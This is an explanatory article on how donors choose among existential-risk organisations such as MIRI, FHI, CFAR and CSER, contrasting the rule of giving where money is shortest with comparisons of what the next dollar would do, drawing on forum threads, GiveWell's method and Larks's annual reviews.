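# How donors choose among existential-risk organisations: funding gaps and donor coordination

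## Existential-risk organisations, their donors and the 2014 proposal

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Commonly cited examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. A small number of research institutes and charities work to reduce such risks, and most of them depend on grants and donations. Since at least 2012, donors have argued publicly about how to choose among these organisations, because the usual method of comparing charities by their results works badly for existential risk.

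### The organisations

Five organisations come up often in the early debate. One is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014), a post on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular among MIRI's supporters, describes the institute's work as warning scientists and the public about very capable AI, and doing foundational research on goal systems that would keep such an AI predictable and friendly to people.

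The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied existential risk and other large questions about the future of civilisation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024, according to EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a similar but younger group at Cambridge. In 2014 the two groups, which might appeal to the same donors, shared a manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (2014) introduces him as project manager of CSER and as senior manager of FHI and its programmes, which included a collaboration with the insurer Amlin on systemic risk.

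The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran paid workshops on clear thinking, hoping that better reasoners would do better work on problems like these. The Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity, built up the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Both claimed some indirect effect on existential risk, though neither worked mainly on it, and donors weighed them against MIRI and FHI.

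### Why their results resist comparison

A charity that hands out bed nets can count the nets, and randomised trials have measured how much nets reduce child deaths from malaria. A donor can therefore estimate the charity's cost per death averted and compare it with another health charity's. The estimate may be rough, but the two figures are in the same unit.

Existential-risk work offers no such unit. Success means that a catastrophe does not happen, and nobody can observe the world in which a given institute never existed. The observable results are mostly ideas. In *Express interest in an "FHI of the West"* (2024), Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, asked who would join a successor to FHI after its closure and listed concepts that its staff had coined or developed. These include the case for making existential risk a global priority, statistical bounds on the rate of natural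 extinction, and the "vulnerable world hypothesis", roughly the conjecture that some future invention will wreck civilisation unless institutions change. A donor can think all of these important without knowing how much they lowered any risk or what each of them cost.

Influence on governments is no easier to measure. In John Maxwell's *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2012), a LessWrong thread based on his correspondence with FHI, a reader asked what the institute's "policy impact" amounted to. The reply from FHI's side was that its researchers gave presentations to officials and military people, who listened and asked good questions, but the researchers were not sure how much of this had changed any policy.

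Some people counted outputs instead. LessWrong's *Future of Humanity Institute (FHI)* indexes a September 2011 post by Kaj Sotala comparing what the Singularity Institute and FHI had achieved between 2008 and 2010. But people disagreed about which outputs should count. In 2014 one LessWrong commenter called MIRI exceptionally unproductive because it had only a few peer-reviewed papers after a decade of funding. Another answered that the long series of blog posts by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was more useful than nearly all academic papers. A third thought the posts were mainly advertising, which mattered only if it brought in donors or researchers. The commenters mostly agreed on what MIRI had produced, so a better count would not have settled their dispute.

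Professional grantmakers had the same trouble. Open Philanthropy, which became the field's largest funder and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, wrote on a grant page that it supported MIRI partly because MIRI had done good in the past, apart from its technical research, in ways that would have been hard to predict. Its example was that MIRI had been among the first to set out in detail the problem of giving an AI the right values. That record is a reason to expect more unforeseen benefits, though their value is hard to estimate.

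All of this depends on two quantities that an estimate for bed nets can mostly leave out: how likely the catastrophe is, and how much weight the people who would otherwise live in the far future should have. GiveWell, a non-profit that recommends charities largely on evidence of their effects, discussed both with a research associate of FHI (GiveWell, *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013*, 2013), but did not quickly reach a public position. In an email exchange in early 2014, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) discussed the complaint that GiveWell was evasive about the far future. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, conceded that it had been somewhat tight-lipped and attributed this to difficulty in conveying his views. Donors in 2014 therefore had no ranking from a trusted evaluator to rely on.

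### Who gives

Individuals give anything from a few dollars to a large part of a fortune, and MIRI depended on them heavily. Its autumn 2016 fundraiser raised $589,248 from 251 donors, an average of about $2,350 each, according to *MIRI update and fundraising case*.

Pooled funds collect money from many people and let a few managers who know the field choose the grants. The Long-Term Future Fund is the best-known example. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a related model, distributing money from a handful of wealthy donors through grant rounds.

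Large foundations employ staff to investigate and can change an institute's finances with one decision. In 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended £1,620,452, then just under $2 million, in general support for FHI, including an earlier grant for hiring a biosecurity researcher (Open Philanthropy, 2017). According to the EA Forum page, by July 2022 FHI had received more than $20 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, funded most of the Open Philanthropy grants.

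University institutes can also apply for ordinary academic grants, but these usually come with conditions, so an unrestricted donation could fund things that a larger grant could not. One FHI researcher told LessWrong readers in 2012 that extra donations would free staff from writing applications and from "slavishly following the requirements" of the grants they already held. They also wanted to do more public outreach, which academic funders were unlikely to pay for.

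### The vocabulary of need

Five terms describe an organisation's need for money, and donors often use them loosely. One invented budget is enough to keep them apart.

A hypothetical institute has eight staff, and its present work costs $1.2 million a year, or $100,000 a month. Next year it wants to hire two more researchers at a combined cost of $300,000, so its budget is $1.5 million. It expects to receive $1 million: $800,000 from a foundation and $200,000 from regular donors. It has $300,000 in the bank.

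Its *runway* is the number of months it could operate on its reserves with no new income, here three.

Its *funding gap* is its stated budget or target minus the money it has secured or expects, which comes to $500,000. The figure depends a little on bookkeeping, since a director willing to spend all the reserves could subtract them too and announce a gap of $200,000. It also depends on which donations count as expected. The FHI researcher who answered questions in Maxwell's thread treated a regular donation with a promised end date as equivalent to a lump sum, but considered regular gifts without any commitment "a bit more iffy".

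*Room for more funding* is the amount an organisation could still use well beyond what it already expects to receive. Suppose the director could also put $200,000 into useful outreach, but after that knows nobody else worth hiring. The institute's room is then $700,000, or $200,000 more than its gap. In another year the room might be smaller than the gap, if the director set an ambitious target and could not find the people to meet it. One participant in the 2012 thread judged that FHI's room for small donations had grown a good deal that year, and that a shortage of suitable staff had been the tighter limit in earlier years.

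MIRI's 2016 fundraiser is a real example of the same distinction. It fell about $160,000 short of its $750,000 target, and gifts in November and December made up the difference. But *MIRI update and fundraising case* described the institute as still fairly short of funds and said further donations would probably have a large effect on its hiring plans.

A *funding crunch* is a shortage that will soon force an organisation to cut staff or work unless money arrives. The invented institute has a gap of $500,000 but no crunch. If it raises nothing more, it drops the two hires, takes $200,000 from the bank to pay its present staff, and ends the year with $100,000 in reserve. Everyone keeps their job. If the foundation withdraws its $800,000, however, the institute faces a crunch, because the regular donors' $200,000 and the $300,000 in the bank will together last five months, after which the director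 must dismiss people. The gap also grows to $1.3 million and the room to $1.5 million, although the institute's plans have not changed.

FHI had a milder form of this problem in 2012, when two of its researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, were paid from what the institute called "non-assigned" funding until it could find grants for them. Such reserves let an institute keep staff between grants, which is one reason a donor may think a longer runway is worth funding in itself. FHI planned to put much of the 2017 grant into its reserves.

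The *value of the next dollar* (economists would say its marginal value) is the good done by one more dollar, given what the organisation already has. The invented institute would spend its money in this order:

| Total money for the year | What the last dollars pay for |
|---|---|
| Up to $1.2 million | The eight present staff |
| $1.2 million to $1.5 million | Two more researchers |
| $1.5 million to $1.7 million | Outreach |
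| Above $1.7 million | Little that the director thinks worthwhile |

If the director has ranked the uses well, each band does less good per dollar than the one above it. With the foundation's grant, a donor's first $200,000 lets the institute keep its reserves, and the next $300,000 pays for the new researchers. Without the grant, the same gift keeps existing staff in their jobs. Donors can learn from the accounts what a dollar would buy, but they still have to judge how much good the work would do, which is difficult for the reasons described above. Two new researchers at one institute could easily do more good than keeping eight at another.

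### The 2014 comment

Daniel Dewey of FHI published *The Future of Humanity Institute could make use of your money* on LessWrong, a forum devoted to reasoning and AI that FHI helped sponsor. LessWrong's index dates the post to 26 September 2014. Dewey wanted to correct the belief that being part of an old and famous university guaranteed FHI money and long-term stability. MIRI's executive director added that he agreed, although MIRI drew on the same donors.

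Readers were already choosing by different criteria. One gave $30 and explained that MIRI's approach seemed too narrow, while FHI's breadth made sense when so little was known about where the threats lay. The donor compared the institutes' research strategies and did not consider their finances.

Another commenter mentioned a heuristic that had been "thrown around" for deciding between the two, which was to "fund whichever one has more room for more funding" or whichever was in the worse funding crunch at the time. Since LessWrong was a hub for an unusually large number of donors to both, the commenter suggested "a (semi-)annual discussion on these matters with representatives from the various organizations" and asked how feasible that would be. Those who replied were friendly but didn't set a date.

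The heuristic was advice only for someone who already thought well of both MIRI and FHI and needed to choose between them. It doesn't help decide whether either deserved support. Its two criteria, room for more funding and a funding crunch, can also favour different organisations. With its foundation grant secure, the hypothetical institute has room for $700,000 and is in no danger. Another organisation that needs $150,000 by the spring to keep its only three employees has much less room but is in a crunch.

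The comment raises the questions of which rule a donor should follow and whether discussion can provide the information that rule requires. A donor might give where money is shortest, where the next dollar would do the most good, or according to some other test. Representatives can easily report their bank balances and when their grants end, but twice a year may not be often enough, since an institute with five months of money could run out between meetings. Expected income is harder to report because it depends partly on what the other donors in the discussion intend to do, and each of them may be waiting to hear the others' plans. If a donor wants to know the value of the next dollar, representatives would also have to say how good their own work is to the people deciding whether to fund it.

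## The case for giving to the organisation shortest of money

Most people who recommended the heuristic from the 2014 comment, here called the gap-and-crunch rule, did so in a sentence or two, but there is a stronger case for it than they gave.

### Why a shortage could decide the choice

If two organisations would do equal good with equal money, the next dollar does more good at whichever has less, because returns diminish, as they did in the hypothetical institute's budget. This can be true even if the organisation with less money is somewhat worse at using it. If the good an organisation does grows with the logarithm of its money, a donor should prefer an organisation with half its rival's money unless the rival is more than twice as good at using it.

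When an institute runs short of money and dismisses its staff, they take other jobs, and the same money a year later doesn't bring the team back. When FHI advertised a post in late 2012, it wanted to hire four of the applicants but had money for only one, according to an interview with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that Open Philanthropy published in 2014. A year later FHI hired a second, but by then a different project had taken a third. A gift that prevents an institute from breaking up keeps people who already know the work and each other, and saves the cost of recruiting and training a new team.

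An undergraduate with $180 to give made this argument in January 2015, after CFAR announced that its fundraiser had four days left and stood at about a third of its target. The donor had planned to support the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, and thought that extra money for a well-funded CFAR would probably do much less good than nets. But the donor argued that keeping CFAR in existence could be worth much more than adding to its budget, just as the world gains a great deal from having Wikipedia and little from overfunding it. CFAR needed roughly $400,000 a year in donations, which could instead save 80 people at $5,000 per life. The donor doubted that one year of CFAR's work would save 80 lives but felt sure that ten years of it would save more than 800.

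That calculation compares all of CFAR's work with all of its cost. It justifies a $180 gift only if the gift raises CFAR's chance of survival roughly in proportion to the share of the funding gap it fills. The donor partly addressed this difficulty by arguing that someone else would always keep the malaria charity going, while CFAR might find nobody else.

A shortage is also much easier to observe than the quality of research or teaching. In December 2013 CFAR told readers that it had essentially no savings, fixed expenses of about $40,000 a month and a $30,000 loan to repay in March. The same post described a trial of whether its workshops helped people, in which CFAR randomly admitted 15 applicants and used 17 others as controls. A year later the staff found no visible rise in income, happiness or exercise. They did find gains in self-reported emotional stability and in confidence about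 solving problems, but the trial could detect only very large effects on income, and CFAR still didn't know how well its workshops worked.

Later appeals made the shortage even clearer. For its 2023 fundraiser, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that had recently cut its budget, published three targets and the runway each would buy: $750,000 for nine months, $2.17 million for twelve and $3.18 million for fifteen. A donor comparing gaps would have to decide which of the three to count, and the largest is more than four times the smallest. Funding gaps are harder to judge across a whole field. *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain*, a post written while the Future of Life Institute was distributing its first AI safety grants, acknowledged that individuals outside the institute might find it exceedingly difficult to evaluate the field's funding gaps unless they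 were major donors.

### The argument in December 2013

The rule of giving to the organisation shortest of money had its clearest supporters at the end of 2013. A LessWrong reader's mother had offered to give to a charity of his choice for Christmas, and he asked where the money should go. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, had said he found it hard to tell whether donations did more good at MIRI, FHI, the Centre for Effective Altruism or CFAR.

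The executive director of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within the Centre for Effective Altruism, thought this was to be expected because the organisations had similar aims and supported one another, which made their effects hard to separate. He guessed that for anyone who accepted the basic picture, the key issue would be "which organisation has the most pressing room for more funding at the moment?" and the merits of each strategy would matter less. His employer was among the candidates for funding, and he disclosed his affiliation.

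Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning when MIRI and CFAR were raising money at the same time. He wrote on Facebook that gifts had been so lopsided that he thought the next dollar was more valuable at CFAR, at least until CFAR completed its fundraiser. He added that this applied only to the current fundraisers and did not settle the general question. MIRI then reached its fundraising goal three weeks early and, in *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* (2013), told anyone still undecided between the two to give to CFAR.

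MIRI's advice to give to CFAR is more credible because organisations rarely send donors elsewhere, though MIRI was not neutral, since it called CFAR its "child organization". It matters more that MIRI had pulled ahead in fundraising largely because of a matching offer, so nobody needed to conclude that donors had examined CFAR and found it worse. Under the terms announced in MIRI (2013), the investor Peter Thiel matched ordinary gifts one for one, but gave three dollars for every dollar from a "new large donor", meaning someone who had previously given MIRI less than $5,000 in total and now gave at least $5,000. Ten such donors gave, which MIRI considered unusually many and the main reason the fundraiser finished early.

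Another participant thought the question less important than it looked and cited a half-joking maxim that harder choices matter less. If a donor can't decide between two options, the options are probably close in value, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. This would suit the gap-and-crunch rule, because the donor could stop comparing the organisations' research and compare their bank balances instead.

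The reply was that this choice was hard because people lacked information, not because they had good evidence that the options were equal. A further comment suggested telling the two cases apart by estimating the value of each option, investigating for a month, and estimating again. If the figures go from 38 and 41 in March to 42 and 40 in April, the order has changed but the decision hardly matters. If they go from 38 and 41 to 1,500 and 90, and then to 150 and 190, the donor is just as undecided but has good reason to keep investigating. The commenter allowed an exception for very large stakes, where even a proportionally small difference could be worth a lot.

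The gap-and-crunch rule still holds in a weaker form despite this objection. A donor who must give today and has no reason to expect one organisation to be better than the other should still choose the one with less money, because the argument from diminishing returns requires only that the donor expect them to be equally good. But the donor's ignorance makes research into the organisations more valuable, and a tenfold difference in quality, if research could reveal one, would matter far more than a twofold difference in budgets.

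### What FHI needed between 2012 and 2014

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is the best-documented case of an institute explaining to small donors why it was short of money. In the 2012 thread *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that the full-time research team had grown to seven, its largest yet, but that FHI still could not employ several people it wanted. It also hoped to expand its work on machine intelligence, the risks of synthetic biology, and surveillance.

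By the Christmas 2013 discussion, FHI had 13 staff and received about 80% of its income from academic and industry grants and about 20% from philanthropy. Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that academic funders expected "lean and tight" applications, which typically covered researchers' salaries, perhaps a workshop or conference, and a bare minimum of administration. These grants did not cover outreach, advising governments or hosting visitors, so existing staff did the unfunded work. In the previous year he had been staff manager, fundraiser, grant writer, press officer, administrator, event organiser and researcher, and Nick Bostrom, the director, had lost research time to similar tasks. Industry money had since paid for two more core staff, which made the problem less severe.

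Keeping Armstrong and Sandberg between grants had used up FHI's reserve fund. Ó hÉigeartaigh was trying to rebuild it, because the money for several other researchers would run out in late 2014. He ranked the uses of new donations in this order:

1. the reserve fund;
2. projects that are hard to fund in the normal way, such as prizes for student theses;
3. core activities;
4. a research assistant for the senior researchers;
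5. new researchers, or freeing existing ones from restricted grants.

The ranking combined how much each use of the money would add to FHI's output with how unlikely academic funders were to pay for it. New researchers may have come last partly because universities and research councils pay for researchers. The order could change with circumstances and with the size of the gift, since FHI might have to fund a new post in full or not at all.

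In the April 2014 interview that Open Philanthropy published, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that FHI had an annual budget of about £700,000 and about £100,000 in reserves and general-purpose funds. That would cover less than two months of spending, but FHI was in no danger of closing that summer because its two main projects ran until August 2015 and April 2016.

| Additional money | What FHI might do with it |
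|---|---|
| About £60,000 | Add some £50,000 to reserves; offer thesis prizes; bring journalists to Oxford |
| About £600,000 | Hire core staff; replace the project money that paid Bostrom until August 2015; extend contracts; free researchers from restrictive grants; hire in new fields |
| About £3 million | Start a joint programme with CSER or the Future of Life Institute; study particular risks in depth; invite senior visitors |

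These figures are part of the reason a small unrestricted gift might do more than its size suggests. A researcher cost about £55,000 a year with bare essentials, so roughly £14,000 could keep one at FHI for three months while a grant application was pending. Without that money, the researcher might leave, or FHI might have to take whatever grant came first, with its conditions. A gift could also pay part of an administrator's salary, and the administrator would take over applications and reports that Bostrom or Armstrong would otherwise write. In the 2012 thread, Muehlhauser called this possibly the best use of extra funding for FHI, because ten more hours of such researchers' time on existential risk would be hard to beat for the price.

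Unrestricted money could also attract other money. Ó hÉigeartaigh had noticed that grant reviewers liked to see an applicant commit funds of its own. A foundation that typically paid half the cost of a project had expressed interest in CSER, which he also managed, and he thought donations and seed funding might cover the other half for the first year.

All of this comes from a manager describing his own institute's needs. His interviewer, Nick Beckstead, also worked for FHI and warned readers that he might be biased towards asking easy questions. Nobody published a count of the hours that gifts had freed. The explanation is still more useful to a donor than the size of a funding gap alone, because the donor can see what the money would buy and why the existing funders would not pay for it.

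### Whether a gap reflects other donors' doubts

An organisation may be short of money because other donors looked at it and decided not to give. If so, the shortage is evidence about its quality, and a donor who treats two organisations as equal and then gives to the one with less money ignores that evidence.

During CFAR's appeal in January 2015, a reader suggested that its funding shortfall was a sign that people thought it less effective than they used to. CFAR had met a target of $150,000 the year before and was now far from a smaller one of $120,000. Its staff replied that donations were lumpy, that a few large gifts had provided much of the previous year's support, and that a lot of money usually arrived at the end. They recommended asking people who knew the workshops rather than inferring bad work from missing donations. The reader also gave, and the drive closed at $119,269, with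 about two-thirds of the money arriving in the last four days.

MIRI's appeal at the end of 2025 went much the same way. When the total was about $547,000, half of it matching funds, a LessWrong reader extrapolated that direct donations would reach only $368,000 by the deadline. They reached $1,802,437, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, and matching brought the total to about $3.4 million. That was 56% of the $6 million goal, but it was the best fundraising result in MIRI's history. A gap in the middle of a campaign is weak evidence that an organisation needs money or that donors doubt it. The gap that remains afterwards is better evidence, but its size depends heavily on how ambitious the target was.

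Some funders read low support as a bad sign. During MIRI's 2025 appeal, a part-time employee of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had promised the matching money, expected that a visible lack of interest in MIRI would tend to make the fund less enthusiastic about supporting it later, though the size of the effect was unclear. A donor who favours the organisation shortest of money would be more inclined to give in the same situation.

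Shortage can also cause the weakness that puts donors off. In an earlier LessWrong exchange, critics complained that much of FHI's research had little to do with AI risk. Someone at FHI answered that a lack of unrestricted money forced it to seek academic grants and do less relevant work for them, and that it would be unfortunate if private funders then held that work against it. This answer suited the institute, but it fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's later account of how the grants worked. The objection that a funding gap reflects an organisation's weakness is weakest where a donor can trace the gap to a cause such as a funder's restrictions or a rival's matching offer. It is strongest where informed donors could easily have given and chose not to.

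### Organisations with other sources of income

In the 2013 discussion, one donor had chosen FHI over MIRI because FHI seemed more underfunded. MIRI had filled all its fundraisers, while FHI was working with an insurance company "to stay afloat". Ó hÉigeartaigh confirmed that a grant had ended, a follow-on application had failed, and FHI had relied heavily on the insurance project to keep key people. But he also wanted the project because it brought academic prestige and new audiences, and drew on a large source of money that other existential-risk organisations couldn't reach.

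He added that FHI, his own institute, could usually get a grant for something reasonably close to what it wanted to do, whereas MIRI, CFAR and the Centre for Effective Altruism might not have that option. He would therefore be "very reluctant to see too much funding diverted" from them to FHI, even though he thought donations to FHI would do quite a lot of good.

This concession limits the rule but doesn't refute it. An institute can have enough money overall but too little unrestricted money, and this problem persisted at FHI. *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain* reports that Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director, was still describing operations as a bottleneck that depended on private donations. Donors will miss this kind of shortage if they compare total budgets, but looking only at unrestricted income will lead them to overstate FHI's need relative to an organisation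 with no grants.

### Whether the rule rewards poor planning

If donors always rescue whichever organisation is about to run out of money, managers have less reason to keep reserves. An organisation that saves a year's expenses looks less needy than one that spends everything, so it gets less.

CFAR was short of money in December 2013 partly by choice. It said openly that it had run a summer programme for mathematically gifted high-school students that year, knowing that this would exhaust its money at about the time of the winter fundraiser. The programme cost about $50,000 in direct expenses, of which two companies had sponsored $20,000. The remaining $30,000 equalled about three weeks of CFAR's fixed costs. The staff judged the programme important enough to justify the risk, and told donors that if the fundraiser went poorly, CFAR could not afford to continue its core operations.

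A donor could reasonably dislike being put in that position. But refusing to help any organisation with empty reserves would also have punished FHI, which had spent its reserve as intended, on keeping two researchers. Donors can judge management better by how an organisation spent its reserve than by the fact that the reserve is gone. Donors may also give less automatically than the objection implies. CFAR's staff suspected that some people had given extra in the winter of 2013 as one-time help for a young and vulnerable organisation, and did not assume that they would do it again.

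### When money is not the limit

An organisation may be short of money and still unable to use more of it well. One participant in the 2013 discussion had heard staff of MIRI, FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism say that they needed qualified people more than funds. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that finding the right people came first. But he said that throughout his two and a half years at FHI, there had always been someone the institute wanted and couldn't afford. He did not see how FHI could have made an offer if another good candidate had appeared that week.

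Whether an organisation can hire enough good people to use a gift matters to a large foundation, but not to someone giving a few thousand pounds. In the April 2014 interview he said that talent would become a more significant limit if FHI suddenly received something like £2 million, though he thought a more systematic search could easily overcome it. He expected more difficulty at CSER, where a grant of about £5 million would require a full-time director and eight or nine postdoctoral researchers. Finding the director might be significantly difficult, and filling the last four or five research posts moderately so.

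FHI eventually lost its team, as an organisation might in a funding crunch, but neither money nor recruitment could have fixed the problem because it lacked permission to hire. Out of its 2017 grant from Open Philanthropy, it planned to add £1 million to its unrestricted reserves, bringing them to about £1.327 million, which would have gone far beyond the first item on Ó hÉigeartaigh's list. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which the institute belonged, froze its hiring and fundraising. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* reproduces an account in which the institute lost lead researchers and a promising group of junior ones because of the freeze. In late 2023, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

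## The case for comparing what the next dollar would do

After Oxford froze FHI's hiring, the institute could not have turned a large donation into new researchers, however good its work was. Some donors therefore start by comparing what the next dollar would do at each organisation. Like supporters of the gap-and-crunch rule, they accept that returns diminish, but they think a funding gap only limits how much an organisation should receive, and they use the comparison to choose which organisation to fund.

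### GiveWell's method

GiveWell worked out much of this approach for global health charities. In 2011, Holden Karnofsky wrote about simple ways to check for room for more funding, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Room for more funding*. GiveWell's *Room for more funding* (2016) argues that an outstanding programme is not enough reason to support a charity, because a donor also needs to know how additional donations would change the charity's activities.

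The Against Malaria Foundation's experience shows why donors should compare what the next dollar would do. GiveWell ranked the foundation first at the end of 2011, which brought it more than $10 million over the next two years. It then struggled to find places to distribute bed nets. At the end of 2013 GiveWell stopped recommending donations until the foundation had committed most of its money, saying that it had not lowered its opinion of the work. GiveWell's *Our updated top charities* restored the foundation to the list in 2014, after it had agreed large distributions in Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It also set a target of $10 million, beyond which money would probably do more elsewhere.

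By 2019 the method was more systematic. GiveWell (2019) took the amount each charity said it could use productively over the next three years and subtracted the money it already had or would probably receive. GiveWell called the result a funding gap, though it is closer to room for more funding than to a shortfall against a budget. GiveWell then broke many of these totals down by country or programme, because a charity's uses for money could differ greatly in value.

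For each use, GiveWell estimated how much good a dollar would do compared with a dollar handed directly to a very poor household. It adjusted the estimates for the likely behaviour of other funders, the risk of wasted supplies and the chance that the available monitoring was unrepresentative. It also compared the strength of the organisations. Some of the results were:

| Use of additional money | Size of gap | Value as a multiple of cash transfers | Priority |
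|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria Consortium: preventive malaria medicine in four countries | $36 million | 17 | High |
| Helen Keller International: vitamin A in Cameroon | $1.8 million | 17 | High |
| Helen Keller International: vitamin A in more of Kenya | $1.5 million | 13 | High |
| Deworm the World: treatment in India and Pakistan | $3.5 million | 100 in India, 8 in Pakistan | Lower |
| GiveDirectly: cash transfers | Over $450 million | 1 | Lower |

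GiveDirectly's funding gap was at least 250 times the size of the one in Cameroon, and GiveWell thought highly of GiveDirectly. GiveWell still put Cameroon well ahead, because a dollar there would do an estimated 17 times as much good as a dollar to GiveDirectly.

The Indian programme had a low priority even though its estimate was by far the highest. Deworm the World already had enough in reserve to cover the work for three years, and GiveWell did not think larger reserves would affect the programme's plans in the coming year. A programme can therefore be excellent value on average even if the next dollar given to it changes nothing for some time.

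GiveWell has since simplified the comparison for individual grants. It funds newer programmes whose expected value reaches its "funding bar". In the forum thread *Do the GiveWell charities need money currently*, a GiveWell representative quoted its 2023 explanation that it sets the bar at a level where it expects to be able to fund everything above it. If GiveWell has less money, the bar must rise. Each grant then needs to be compared only with the bar, though the bar depends on what all the other opportunities are worth.

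### An example with two organisations

According to Effective Altruism Concepts, Max Dalton and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that a model of how impact varies with funding is generally clearer or more accurate than a funding gap. Evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds draw curves of this kind. An invented example with two organisations shows what a curve adds.

Organisation A announces a funding gap of $1 million and would do 5 units of good with every $1,000 until the gap is filled. Organisation B announces a gap of $200,000 and would do 12 units of good with every $1,000 until its gap is filled. B could use more money after that, but the good done by each further $1,000 falls linearly, from 12 units at $200,000 to 3 units at $600,000.

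A donor with $50,000 would do 250 units of good at A and 600 at B. A's gap is five times as large, but this donor will not come close to filling either, so the size of the gaps makes no difference.

For a donor with $1 million it does make a difference. B should come first, but only until its next $1,000 does no more good than A's. If *x* is the number of thousands of dollars that B has received, then between $200,000 and $600,000 its next $1,000 is worth

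12 − 0.0225 × (*x* − 200) units.

This equals 5 when *x* is about 511. The donor should therefore give B about $511,000 and A the remaining $489,000. Moving another $1,000 from A to B would lose 5 units of good at A and gain slightly less than 5 at B.

| How the donor divides $1 million | Good done at A | Good done at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to A, which has the larger gap | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
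| In proportion to the announced gaps | 4,167 | 2,000 | 6,167 |
| $200,000 to B, the rest to A | 4,000 | 2,400 | 6,400 |
| $511,000 to B, the rest to A | 2,445 | 5,044 | 7,489 |

A donor who fills B's announced gap and then stops does better than one who gives everything to A, but still loses over 1,000 units. B's director might have announced $200,000 because next year's plan cost that much, or because a larger figure seemed greedy. Either way, well after that gap was filled, B could still make better use of money than A.

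All of this depends on the estimates. Suppose B's work is worth a third of what the donor thought, so that its first dollars do 4 units of good per $1,000. The $50,000 gift should then go to A, where it would do 250 units of good instead of 200. The large donor should also give everything to A, which would produce 5,000 units, compared with about 4,126 under the original division.

The small donor's estimate for B is 2.4 times the estimate for A, so overestimating B by more than that factor is enough to make A the better choice. Two smaller errors can have the same effect. If the donor has rated B 1.6 times too high and A 1.6 times too low, the true values are 7.5 for B and 8 for A, which makes A slightly better.

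B can still be the better choice when the donor is uncertain about it. If the donor thinks that 12 and 4 units are equally likely, B's expected value is 8, which is more than A's 5. However, a donor who examines many organisations and picks the highest estimate will often pick one whose estimate is too high, so it is safer to move rough estimates towards the average before comparing them. If this reduces B from 12 to 7 and raises A from 5 to 6, the small gift still goes to B. But if B's whole curve shrinks in the same proportion, the large donor should give B only about $276,000, so a large donor needs better estimates than a small one.

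### Larks's comparisons and the reserves test

For AI safety organisations, the nearest equivalent to GiveWell's comparison was an annual review by a writer known as Larks, which ran from 2016 to 2021. Larks read each organisation's papers from that year, judged their value and compared that value with the organisation's budget. This gave a rough idea of average cost-effectiveness but did not show what more money would do, since an institute may have written its best papers with its first million dollars and have little use for a second million.

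Larks therefore also used reserves to measure how urgently an organisation needed money, adding its cash to grants already promised and dividing the total by the next year's budget. The hypothetical institute described earlier, with $300,000 in the bank and a budget of $1.5 million, would have about nine months of reserves if its foundation had promised the $800,000. Its bank balance alone would last three months at its present rate of spending.

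Larks accepted that reserves are useful, because charities are expensive to create and close, and reserves protect them if a donor suddenly changes their mind. But money in reserve could be doing good now, at the same charity or another. An organisation with large reserves also doesn't have to convince donors of its value, and Larks worried that it might "go rogue". Larks therefore gave less weight to requests from charities that wanted much more than 18 months of runway. A charity with a year's reserves in December can raise money that winter and again the following December before it runs out. Eighteen months of runway covers the year between fundraising seasons and leaves six months to adjust if the next one goes badly.

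The 2018 review shows how much this mattered in practice. Larks estimated some of the reserves below, and the others follow from the cash and budgets Larks reported.

| Organisation | Annual budget | Reserves | Larks's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $3 million | About 24 months | Donate |
| CSER, Cambridge | $1 million | About 15 months | Do not donate |
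| AI Impacts, which studies AI forecasting and strategy | $360,000 | About 13 months | Do not donate |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | $500,000 | About 7 months | Donate |
| Ought, which studies how to automate reasoning | $1 million | About 6 months | Do not donate |

A ranking by reserves alone would have put Ought first and the Center for Human-Compatible AI last. Larks gave to the Center because of the quality and volume of its research. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute may have produced as much as CSER on a far smaller budget, and it wanted money to make part-time researchers full-time, which Larks considered a fairly safe way to grow. Larks was torn about Ought but thought it needed money slightly less than some other groups did. Larks had supported MIRI for years but gave it nothing this time because it disclosed too little about its research. MIRI also had large reserves.

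The measure depends heavily on an organisation's plans. AI Impacts had just over $400,000, which would last about 13 months at its planned budget but more than four years at its 2018 spending of $90,000. An ambitious hiring plan can therefore make a well-funded organisation look short of money. Timing can also distort the figures. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute held about $280,000, but $250,000 of this had arrived shortly before the review, after some other organisations had reported their finances. Larks noted that every organisation ought to look better funded as the giving season goes on.

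Organisations had several reasons to want more than a mechanical test would allow:

- The Global Priorities Institute, a research group at Oxford, had to have the money for a researcher's entire contract of four or five years before it could hire anyone. Larks counted this as a real increase in the cost of funding research there.
- Ought had applied to Open Philanthropy for a new grant, but asked Larks to point out that it expected to have room for more funding even if the application succeeded.
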